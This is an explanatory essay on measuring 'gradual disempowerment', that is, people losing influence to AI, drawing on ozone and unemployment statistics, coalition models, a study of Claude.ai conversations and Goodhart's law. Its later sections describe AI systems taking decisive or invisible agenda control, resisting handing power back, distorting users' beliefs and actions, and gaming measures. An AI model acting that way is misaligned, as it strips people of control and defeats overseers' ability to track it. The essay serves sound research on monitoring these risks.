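# Why AI-driven societal change may resist the measurement strategies of earlier fields

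## What did earlier fields rely on when they measured something diffuse?

Scientists and statisticians often have to track something that has no natural unit, such as damage to the atmosphere or hardship in the labour market. They usually pick a proxy, a quantity they can measure that stands in for one they cannot measure directly. They record it for years to establish a baseline, which shows how the proxy behaved before the change under study, and they judge the change against that baseline. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses the same kind of problem. Researchers want to know what AI is doing to society, above all how much influence people keep over the economy, culture and the state, but they cannot measure this directly. It is unclear whether the older strategy will work for AI, because it worked under conditions that AI may not meet.

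The strategy has six steps. Someone names a concern. Researchers choose a proxy for it, build a baseline and keep monitoring. When the proxy leaves its usual range, they look for the cause. At some point they or a government set a threshold, a value beyond which action is needed. The steps seldom happen in that order, and they did not in the two cases below, ozone over Antarctica and unemployment in the United States.

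### Ozone over Antarctica

In the 1970s people worried that exhaust from the supersonic airliner Concorde, or the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, might thin the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. A proxy already existed in the readings that staff at Halley, a British research station in Antarctica, took with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which gauges the ozone overhead from the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground. According to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by Britain's public research funder, UKRI, they had kept a continuous record since 1956, but for years they only wrote the readings on sheets of paper. Jonathan Shanklin, a physicist at the British Antarctic Survey, was given the job of checking the backlog. For an open day he compared recent readings with older ones, expecting to reassure the public that nothing had changed.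 The readings differed, so he worked through more years to rule out a freak season. By 1984 Halley's spring ozone had thinned by about a third compared with the station's early years.

The size of the fall surprised specialists. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) compared it with models that had projected only small changes for at least the next decade. This is a strong argument for baselines, since nobody needed a correct theory of the damage to see it. Attribution came later. Farman and colleagues noted that air circulation in the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, which pointed to chemistry, and they suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine. Ten years later, in *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985*, Jones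 and Shanklin (1995) could cite theory, field observation and laboratory work that together showed the chlorine came from CFCs.

Scientists set the threshold for the ozone hole by looking at earlier readings. They measure ozone in Dobson units, where 100 units correspond to a layer one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. *How severe is the depletion of the Antarctic ozone layer?*, from the US agency NOAA, gives about 350 units for an Antarctic spring in the early 1970s and about 120 for the lowest values inside the later ozone hole. Scientists draw the edge of the hole at 220 units because, as NASA explains, observers had found no lower values over Antarctica before 1979. The threshold identifies abnormal readings, but it did not oblige anyone to act. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to freeze production of ozone-depleting substances, and Shanklin attributes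 the speed of that decision to a picture that politicians could grasp, a link to skin cancer and the availability of substitutes for CFCs.

The baseline may also have included some ozone loss. UKRI dates the decline to the late 1970s. NOAA says the first signs were visible at Halley in the early 1970s, and that computer simulations place the actual start in the early 1960s. If the simulations are right, Halley had only about five years of readings from an undisturbed atmosphere. The record was still usable as a baseline because the early losses were small compared with later ones.

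Single seasons can still mislead, and anyone who had only the data from 2025 and 2026 would have concluded that the ozone layer was collapsing. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades. WMO (2026), the bulletin of the World Meteorological Organization, reported a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, against a mean of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and still expected the layer to recover later this century.

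### The unemployment rate

Before the 1930s the United States had no monthly count of people without work, and economists did not agree on whom to count, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics recounts in its history of the survey. The Great Depression made the gap urgent and produced widely conflicting estimates. Many early surveys asked jobless people whether they were able and willing to work, which left the answer to depend on the job and the wage they had in mind. By the end of the decade researchers had settled on asking what people had done. Under today's rules a person counts as unemployed if he or she has no job, is available for work and has actively looked for it in the past four weeks, with an exception for people on temporary layoff. The proxy is then a simple ratio:

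unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)

The national household survey began in 1940, and the current series starts in January 1948. The rate has no fixed threshold like the 220-unit line, and officials judge it mostly against its own past.

The unemployment rate is a weaker proxy for hardship than ozone is for protection from ultraviolet light. A presidential committee concluded in 1962 that it could be only an indirect measure of hardship, which depends more on family income. The rate can also fall because people leave the labour force. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that this happened in November 2026, when the rate fell to 4.0% for what economists call the wrong reason. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 in a month and by 1 million in a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation*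 (2026) shows the number of unemployed people falling from 7.8 million to 6.9 million over the same year. Together, these figures imply that the number of people in work hardly changed while the rate dropped by half a percentage point. One economist whom Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong", on the view that most people who want jobs have them, but the rate alone cannot show whether he is right.

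The unemployment baseline also has breaks. The definition of unemployment has changed very little since 1940, but in 1994 the Bureau of Labor Statistics redesigned the questions and moved the survey from paper to computer at the same time. It also adjusts the population estimates behind the figures every January, so even the one-year comparison in the previous paragraph is approximate. There are no data for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the collection.

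### Three conditions behind the strategy

To work well, this sequence needs an object that does not respond to the measure. Reactivity is a change in the thing measured that comes from its being measured or from how people use the measure. A Dobson reading does not affect ozone molecules, but CFC producers have a stake in the result, and some of them broke the rules. Scientists noticed that CFCs were declining more slowly than they should, traced the excess to a source in China, and the Chinese government acted. The producers could hide a factory, but they could not change what the atmosphere contained. In a loose sense ozone did respond to its measurement, since the readings led to a treaty that cut emissions. Reactivity is harmful when it weakens the link between the proxy and the concern. This response did not, because a unit of ozone over Halley still blocks as much ultraviolet light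 as it did before.

Unemployment statistics show a mild form of the harmful kind. They are based on what people tell interviewers, and those answers change as people repeat the survey. Reported unemployment varies with how many times a household has already taken part, which statisticians call rotation group bias. Still, few households would gain from shifting the national rate, and none could shift it alone.

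The strategy also needs an object that changes slowly relative to the record. Statisticians have a formula for how long a record must be, based on the size of the trend and the year-to-year noise. Ozone easily meets this condition, because its decline took more than a decade to become dramatic and CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 50 years or more. Unemployment can move much faster. Heffetz and Reeves, in *Measuring Unemployment in Crisis*, describe a rise from 3.5% in February 2020, the lowest in more than 50 years, to 14.7% that April, the highest since the series began. The jump was still unmistakable because there were seven decades of monthly figures to compare it with. A fast change is harder to measure when it begins before anyone has built a record, or when it alters what the categories mean, so that "employed" no longer describes the same thing as before.

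Lastly, the instrument should be independent, meaning that the thing measured should not control or influence whatever takes and processes the measurement. CFCs do not distort the optics of a spectrophotometer, and researchers can check its readings against satellites and balloon-borne sensors. The household survey is more exposed to influence. The pandemic that threw people out of work in 2020 also disrupted data collection and cut response rates. The government also pays for the survey, and its record is judged partly by the unemployment rate. In 1971 the Nixon administration ended the Bureau's press briefings after the Bureau had described falls in unemployment more soberly than the Secretary of Labor. Federal rules now fix release dates in advance and keep officials from commenting until an hour after publication.

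Ozone meets all three conditions, while unemployment meets each of them partly. Governments have still relied on the unemployment rate for more than eighty years. The conditions are matters of degree, and a measure that falls somewhat short on all of them can still be useful if people know where it falls short.

### AI and the gradual disempowerment hypothesis

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output scores well, first on matching a vast body of text and later on set tasks or people's ratings. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that can use tools such as a web browser and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Evaluations are tests that developers and outside bodies run to learn what a model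 can do and how it behaves.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the concern that most needs a measure. Its hypothesis is that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces human participation in each, without any system seizing power. Most other accounts of catastrophic risk from AI describe a sudden event, such as a system escaping human control. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because economies and states have needed human work and thought to function. A state has much less reason to keep its citizens content if its taxes come from AI profits rather than their labour. Losses in one domain can then spread to others, for instance when companies that profit from automation use their wealth to shape policy and opinion.

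The hypothesis rests on an argument about incentives, not on a measured trend. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century. The scenario still matters for measurement because it allows for a period in which people lose influence over economic decisions while output grows, they stay well off, and familiar indicators look healthy.

### The argument as premises

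The case that AI may defeat the older strategy runs as follows.

1. Earlier measurement strategies relied on an object that did not respond to the measure, that changed slowly relative to the record, and that had no hold over the instrument.
2. AI-driven change violates each of these conditions: AI systems and the organisations around them may respond to measurement, AI may change faster than a baseline can form, and AI may itself supply or process the data.
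3. Therefore the earlier strategies may fail when researchers apply them to AI-driven change.

The parts of the second premise come from different strands of work, and *Gradual Disempowerment* covers them unevenly. On response, Kulveit and colleagues argue that where society already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. They expect companies to face strong incentives to hand authority to AI whatever the law intends, and they cite a 2019 warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure". These arguments give a reason to expect trouble once a statistic carries a reward or a penalty, but they are not evidence that AI systems react to social statistics.

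The paper says that AI development may outpace regulators' ability to adapt. Statisticians have a different job, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that they would also have little time to establish baselines. The paper also says that the influence people have through being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. That alone should not be a great worry, since the ozone hole showed up in the record even though nobody had seen one before. The difference is that Halley's staff had been recording the right quantity for two decades before they knew they would need it.

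The paper gives the least detail on the measuring instrument. It includes a scenario in which laws are so complex that citizens cannot follow them without AI, so anyone assessing the laws would have to use the technology under assessment. The same difficulty arises if language models fill in surveys, or sort and summarise people's responses.

To say that measurement will "fail" could mean that it becomes harder, requiring longer records, more cross-checks and wider margins of error to reach the same confidence, or that it becomes impossible, because no feasible design would recover the quantity. The premises support the weaker reading at most. When the pandemic damaged the unemployment survey, Heffetz and Reeves could still ask how much of the recorded rise came from the measurement itself, because earlier work had identified particular biases to look for. The stronger reading needs a further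 premise, that no choice of proxy, comparison or check could make up for the missing conditions. Kulveit and colleagues do not assert that premise. They call the task challenging, partly because it lacks external reference points, and then propose metrics for the economy, culture and politics.

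## How would anyone measure whether people are losing influence to AI?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest proxies for each domain they discuss. Those for the economy include AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes from AI. For politics, they would track the complexity of legislation, since people have little influence over laws they cannot understand. Scientists could take the threshold for the ozone hole from past readings, but Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that their proxies lack such "external reference points". Nobody knows what share of corporate decisions AI could make before people lost control of companies, and there is no record of a country where people have already lost their influence to AI.

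Each of these proxies requires someone to decide what counts. AI's earnings appear in national accounts as profit for the firm that owns a system or as lower costs for the firm that uses it, and a statistician would have to judge how much of either to credit to AI. When a manager signs a plan that a language model drafted, it is unclear whether to count the company's decision as human or AI. The complexity of legislation is easier to measure, by counting words or cross-references, but tax codes were growing long before language models existed, so added complexity would not by itself be evidence of AI's influence.

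People's share of GDP can also fall while its absolute size grows. Suppose GDP triples while AI's share of it rises from nothing to half. The part that does not come from AI falls from all of GDP to half, but it is 50% larger than before. The amount matters more for buying food or clothes, while the share matters more for anything people compete over, such as land or the attention of politicians. Kulveit and colleagues think growth could hide people's losses in that competition.

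### Trackers of AI use

A few people have started to collect indicators. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, shows metrics on AI's role in economic, cultural and social systems alongside recent news. *Metrics to Track Human Influence*, an entry in an online database of research gaps, lists only two resources. One is the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic reports what people use its models for, and the other is the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Neither yet measures human influence, because the index tracks AI use and the paper is a proposal.

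Trackers like these measure how far AI has spread and leave the reader to infer that people have lost influence. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* disputes that inference. It argues that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they are not necessarily disempowered in any important sense, and many people will welcome the work it does for them. Adoption figures don't distinguish a programmer who has gained influence over her work because she can now build what she has in mind from one who may have lost influence because she ships code she can't read or repair. Kulveit and colleagues themselves consider it an open research question how to distinguish AI that augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. The post suggests adding other evidence to adoption figures, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given sector.

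### Counting who can decide

A more direct approach is to measure control instead of use. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, notes that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. It proposes some based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. The report proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

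Suppose a committee of five people decides by majority. Any three of them can settle a question, which gives 10 minimal coalitions, all of them human. If two AI members join with a vote each, a majority becomes four out of seven. There are then 35 minimal coalitions, of which only 5 consist entirely of people, 20 contain one AI member and 10 contain both. The AI members still need at least two people to win, but a human majority of three to two can no longer settle a question unless at least one AI member joins it.

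Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. They also describe human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people hold decision-making roles, and AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options reach decision-makers. Researchers can apply the same counting to each.

| Arrangement | Size of a minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions | Of these, all human |
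|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Five people and two AI members | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Three people, after automation removes two | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Five people voting on an AI shortlist, counting only the vote | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, counting the shortlist as part of the decision | 4 | 10 | 0 |

If automation removes two people, every remaining coalition is still human, so the composition figure looks perfect and only the other columns show that fewer people decide. The last two rows describe the same committee, and two analysts could both count correctly yet reach different results. One looks only at the vote and finds that people control everything, while the other notes that no option can pass unless the AI lists it and finds that people control nothing without its cooperation. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically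 invisible", since people never hear about the options the AI left out.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This can happen without AI. A committee of five people that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, all five members, so whether the end state is alarming depends on who belongs to the coalition. Boudreaux is considering a case where AI systems are in control, and he gives several reasons why people might not get out of it. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing systems that had become part of every decision-making structure would be costly and complex.

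Coalition counts work best where written rules specify who votes. In most firms and ministries, someone would first have to find out who really decides, which the model does not do. Even in the committee of seven, the count can mislead. If both AI members always vote with the chair, the figure is still 5 out of 35, but the chair now controls three votes and needs only one colleague to win, so influence has moved from the other four people to the chair. The count could also miss a real loss of influence because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, formal authority could persist while effective influence disappears. Moon and Boudreaux conclude that the erosion of agency is measurable. Their model supplies well-defined quantities, but the measuring has barely begun. Boudreaux said in June 2026 that they were still developing "agency audits", which governments, companies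 and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

The largest body of data so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma, who led the project, and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. The other two authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

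In one paper, a person counts as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her view.

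A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion. They compare this with a visit to a doctor, who controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. That control creates a potential for disempowerment, but whether any occurs depends on how the doctor uses it. A small language model first screened out irrelevant conversations, which left 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for every kind of distortion.

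Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might confirm a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe distortion of value judgments and of actions was less common, though each still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use the assistant for, and it could fall simply because more programmers signed up.

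Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message the assistant had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They regard these figures as a likely lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

The ratings are less certain than the size of the sample suggests. The researchers compared the model's ratings with one person's on 50 conversations, 350 ratings in all. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time, compared with the 62.5% expected from random ratings on a four-level scale. About 1% of the screened conversations received a severe rating for distorted beliefs, so if the model wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 200 of them, roughly half the severe cases would be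 false alarms. A check of 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe ones, cannot rule out that error rate. The screening step also misses some cases. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so to study change over time the researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards high-risk topics cannot fully explain the rise, because it also appeared within those topics. The researchers could not separate the other possible explanations. Anthropic had released new models at about that time, users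 may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, and the kind of person who leaves feedback may have changed. Also, as models make fewer plain errors, users have fewer to complain about, so worrying conversations make up a larger share of the feedback even if they are no more common.

The study covers one company's service and looks at each conversation in isolation. Without a comparison group, it cannot show whether people would have got better advice from friends, horoscopes or search engines. It also counts only harm, while the authors expect AI to greatly empower people in many other cases, and measuring the net effect would require counting both.

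### Do these measures capture influence?

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. *Who's in Charge?* measures situational disempowerment, a fairly clear concept but a different one from people's loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state. Sharma and colleagues say that this broader loss, gradual disempowerment, could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Everyone might hold accurate beliefs and act on their own values, yet lack jobs that matter or votes that count. They suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. Chat transcripts cannot test that hypothesis because it concerns firms and markets.

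Researchers even disagree about what counts as a loss. Sharma and colleagues don't consider losing a skill disempowering as long as a person can still see the world accurately and act on their values. Their example is a navigator who relies on GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars. Moon and Boudreaux would worry about this, at least if every navigator forgot, because they want organisations to keep enough expertise to take decisions back from AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* is one of several studies that could inform either view.

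In a 2026 study, people solved game-based problems with an AI assistant and then similar problems alone. This design can detect a lost skill, but someone still has to decide whether the loss matters.

#### Override rates

Boudreaux proposes to watch how often people override an AI recommendation, on the view that a falling rate may be a warning sign. The rate mixes several things together:

override rate = (share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice that people catch) + (share of advice that is right × share of right advice that people reject)

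Two offices can have the same override rate even if one misses far more of its AI's errors. Suppose each receives 1,000 AI recommendations and overrides 20, all of which were wrong, for an override rate of 2%. If the AI made 20 errors in one office and 200 in the other, the first office's staff caught every error and the second's missed 180. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the AI is improving or that the staff have stopped reading its recommendations.

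Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, have the same ambiguity. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users are more likely than new users to let the tool proceed without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often. Whether they seem to have loosened or tightened their control therefore depends on which behavior is measured. They may have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that the tool asks for manual approval by default, so part of the shift may just be users changing a setting to suit themselves.

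People may accept an AI's advice because it is good or because they are not paying attention, and to tell the difference, researchers need to know which advice was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 420 psychology students answered questions and then, in the opening rounds, heard from an assistant that argued either for the correct answer every time or for a wrong one every time. Outside the laboratory, an organisation could plant errors and see whether its staff catch them. Both methods need questions with a right answer, and many of the decisions that matter most for influence, such as what a city should build, do not have one.

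Boudreaux's other warning signs are how much time people have to decide and how broad the AI's authority is. Time seems more useful, because it limits how much people can check. An official with ten seconds per case can't review any of them in depth, whatever the override rate.

#### People's own reports

Researchers could also ask people whether they feel in control, and the forum post includes self-report among its possible signs of disempowerment. But AI may change what people want or expect. Boudreaux thinks that a loss of agency might feel like "a convenience, a relief", and he also says that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations. Both could be true of the same person. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a Google-funded study, links people's use of AI to the agency they feel they gain from it.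 If that is right, heavy users will tend to report gains whether or not they have made any.

The feedback data in *Who's in Charge?* give some reason to think that self-reports may capture only the harms people recognise. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which suggests that they had not noticed. When they had acted against their own values, ratings were well below average, probably because these cases were often identified by users expressing regret.

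Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, but they can also suggest the answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the interviewer described how people sometimes carry on with a task while barely checking the AI's output, then asked participants whether this matched their experience. Some people will agree with a description like that because it sounds reasonable.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid asking people what they want. They define a person's power by how many possible goals he or she could attain, including goals the person does not currently have:

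power = log₂ Σ Cᶻ

Here C is the probability that the person attains a given goal, discounted for delay, and the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent z is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Someone who can choose among eight outcomes with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If an AI system closes off four of them, that person's power drops to 2 bits, even if the system has also persuaded them never to want those four.

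The calculation accounts for what people know and how they behave. This addresses a puzzle from the forum post, in which an AI hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. The person can achieve very little with it, so their measured power stays low. But Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as a goal for AI systems, and it requires a model of how the world works and how people act in it. Nobody has such a model for a whole society, and building one would mean settling most of the questions the measure was supposed to answer.

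### What would remain if AI were slow and inert?

Most of the difficulties above would remain even if developers froze every AI model today and neither the models nor the firms that use them reacted to being measured. A low override rate could still mean either that the AI is accurate or that the people checking it aren't paying attention, as when a manager signs off a deputy's work. Adoption figures would still not distinguish programmers who have gained control from those who have lost it. Researchers would still have to choose which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, choices that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats as partly normative. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even in the much narrower field of military AI.

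The effect on self-reports would persist too, unless "inert" means that AI has no influence on people at all. A television channel can change what its viewers want without reacting to any survey. Frozen models would ease other problems. Researchers could rule out new releases as a cause of the trend in *Who's in Charge?* and follow the same people for years. They could also establish some of the missing reference points by comparing places that use AI heavily with places that do not.

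Much of the difficulty of measuring influence is therefore separate from the three conditions in the argument about AI. It is closer to the old problem of measuring unemployment, where it helped to ask people what they had done rather than whether they were willing to work. A similar approach may be possible for influence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A lender could try this by processing a week's loan applications without its AI system. If the staff could not do it, that would be evidence of lost control, even if they had been overriding the system every day.

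## Why does a measure weaken when its object can respond to it?

Suppose a regulator began to reward lenders that can process a week's loan applications without their AI system. Some lenders would rebuild their expertise, while others would train a small team only to pass the test and otherwise keep relying on AI. The pass rate would rise either way, so the regulator could no longer use it to judge how many lenders can do without AI. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have described measures weakening in this way, but they disagree about the cause and about how useful the measures remain.

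### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and is much broader. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out that Goodhart can hardly have opposed targets in general, because he advised on the New Zealand law of 1989 that began modern inflation targeting. The post argues that if a vaccination programme aims to reduce smallpox cases, the number of cases is still a good measure of smallpox. Goodhart's law is about proxies that people use for control. One reader replied that nobody can count smallpox cases, only detected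 or reported ones, and that a health service could cut those by testing less. The dispute hardly matters for measuring people's influence over society, because nobody has a direct count of that influence and every candidate measure is a proxy.

In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell described a version of this problem in social programmes. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the likelier it is to "distort and corrupt" the very processes that it should monitor (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Campbell's law therefore includes damage to the thing measured. When a school teaches only what is on the test, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse too.

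In 1976, Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to predict the effects of new policies. Economists had estimated these models from past behaviour, such as how much people saved when taxes fell. But people base their saving partly on the policies they expect, so a new policy can change the relation the model relies on. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

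A classroom example in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) helps to distinguish Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the Lucas critique. Students who sit near the front usually get better grades. Under Goodhart's law, if a teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the relationship will probably disappear, although no student has tried to deceive anyone. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade will depend on where students sit, they will compete for the front seats and grades will become a worse measure of learning, as Campbell's law predicts. The Lucas critique applies even if the teacher takes no interest in seats. If she starts posting recordings of her lessons online, keen students may stop bothering to sit at the front, and the old relationship will weaken because of a policy that had nothing to do with seating.

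Researchers measuring AI's effects should probably worry about the Lucas critique even when no reward depends on their figures. A manager's signature on a plan used to be fair evidence that people had thought it through, because somebody had to write it. Once a language model can write the plan, the signature is weaker evidence, even if nobody is trying to game the measure.

The philosopher Ian Hacking asked more generally which things change because people classify them. He called a kind interactive if its members can become aware of the classification and act differently as a result, and indifferent if they cannot. Quarks are indifferent, but a child who receives a diagnosis may start to live up to it or fight it, and doctors may then have to revise the diagnosis. Hacking also counted microbes as indifferent, even though bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, because they are not aware of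 what people do to them. This distinction is awkward for measurement, because a drug stops working once bacteria have adapted to it, whether or not they are aware of anything. Similarly, a developer could train an AI system until it scores well on some measure, and the measure could lose its value whether or not the system understands it.

### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, so the regulator picks the cases that score high on the proxy.

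The simplest mechanism, regressional Goodhart, needs nothing more than an imperfect proxy. Suppose that each score is the true value plus a random error, that the errors are independent of the true values, and that both follow a bell curve. The best estimate of the true value is then

expected true value = mean + (score − mean) × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

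If a score is the sum of true value and luck, and both have a mean of zero and the same variance, a case that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. This gap appears even when nobody cheats, because a regulator who picks high scores is selecting for luck as well as true value, and a high score usually reflects some of each.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. Both are right. The formula removes the bias from the estimate, so a regulator who knows the two variances will know that a case scoring 3 is probably a 1.5. But the regulator still can't tell which cases were lucky, and the highest scorer will often not be the best case.

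In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. The proxy may also have been too simple from the start. *Against proxy* considers proxies that respond to only some of the features that matter, such as a step count used as a measure of health. The count may be a decent guide among people who walk an ordinary amount, but someone who tries to maximise it may walk on an injured foot. *Embedded Agency* warns that the relationship between proxy and goal can change sharply and unexpectedly, since nothing in the ordinary range shows where it ends.

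Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator's own intervention changes the link between proxy and goal. A planner might use measured wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, but enough windmills will slow the wind. A teacher who drills students in general test technique will raise their marks on two different tests. But marks on one test may then predict marks on the other less well, because the students now differ less in a skill that both tests reward.

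The last variant, adversarial Goodhart, involves another party with its own goals and is the closest to Campbell's law. Sometimes the regulator creates the incentive. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts how the authorities in French colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. An adversary can also do harm without a bounty. A supplier that knows which metric a regulator will use can filter the cases beforehand to favour those in which an error in the metric serves its interests. The regulator then chooses from a pool that the supplier has shaped, even if no score is falsified.

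Regressional and extremal Goodhart can both occur even when the object being measured cannot respond. If researchers surveyed 500 companies, picked the ten where staff seemed to have the most control over AI, and found lower figures when they surveyed those ten again, regression to the mean alone could explain the fall. A gap between a proxy and the true value is therefore not enough to show that the object reacted to being measured.

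### When some can game more than others

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, ask how much an observer can still learn when people do adjust their scores. People in their model differ in two respects. One is their natural action, meaning what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it. The other is their gaming ability, which depends on how cheaply they can push the score up. In the simplest version,

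score = natural action + stakes × gaming ability

If everyone is equally able to game a measure, all scores rise by the same amount and no information is lost. An observer who knows about the gaming can subtract it, and the ranking is unchanged even if the observer doesn't know. The measure loses information when gaming ability varies. In the made-up example below, the natural action is the percentage of AI recommendations that a lender's staff would review properly if no reward depended on it.

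| Lender | Natural action | Gaming ability | Score when stakes are 1 | Score when stakes are 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 4 | 64 | 72 |
| C | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

At low stakes the ranking is still correct, although the gaps have narrowed, but at high stakes it has reversed and the score mostly reflects gaming ability. More generally, if gaming ability is unrelated to natural action and varies just as much, natural action accounts for half of the variance in scores when the stakes are 1, a fifth when they are 2 and a tenth when they are 3. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the scores to more observers can worsen the information for those who already had them. A researcher who publishes a little-noticed statistic on AI use may therefore end up with worse information if investors start to read it too.

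Gaming does less damage when the trait being measured and the ability to game the measure go together. If the most careful lenders were also always the best at raising their scores, their ranking would stay the same. Some observers may even value gaming ability. A college might be happy to admit students who are good at preparing for tests, since they will have more tests to prepare for.

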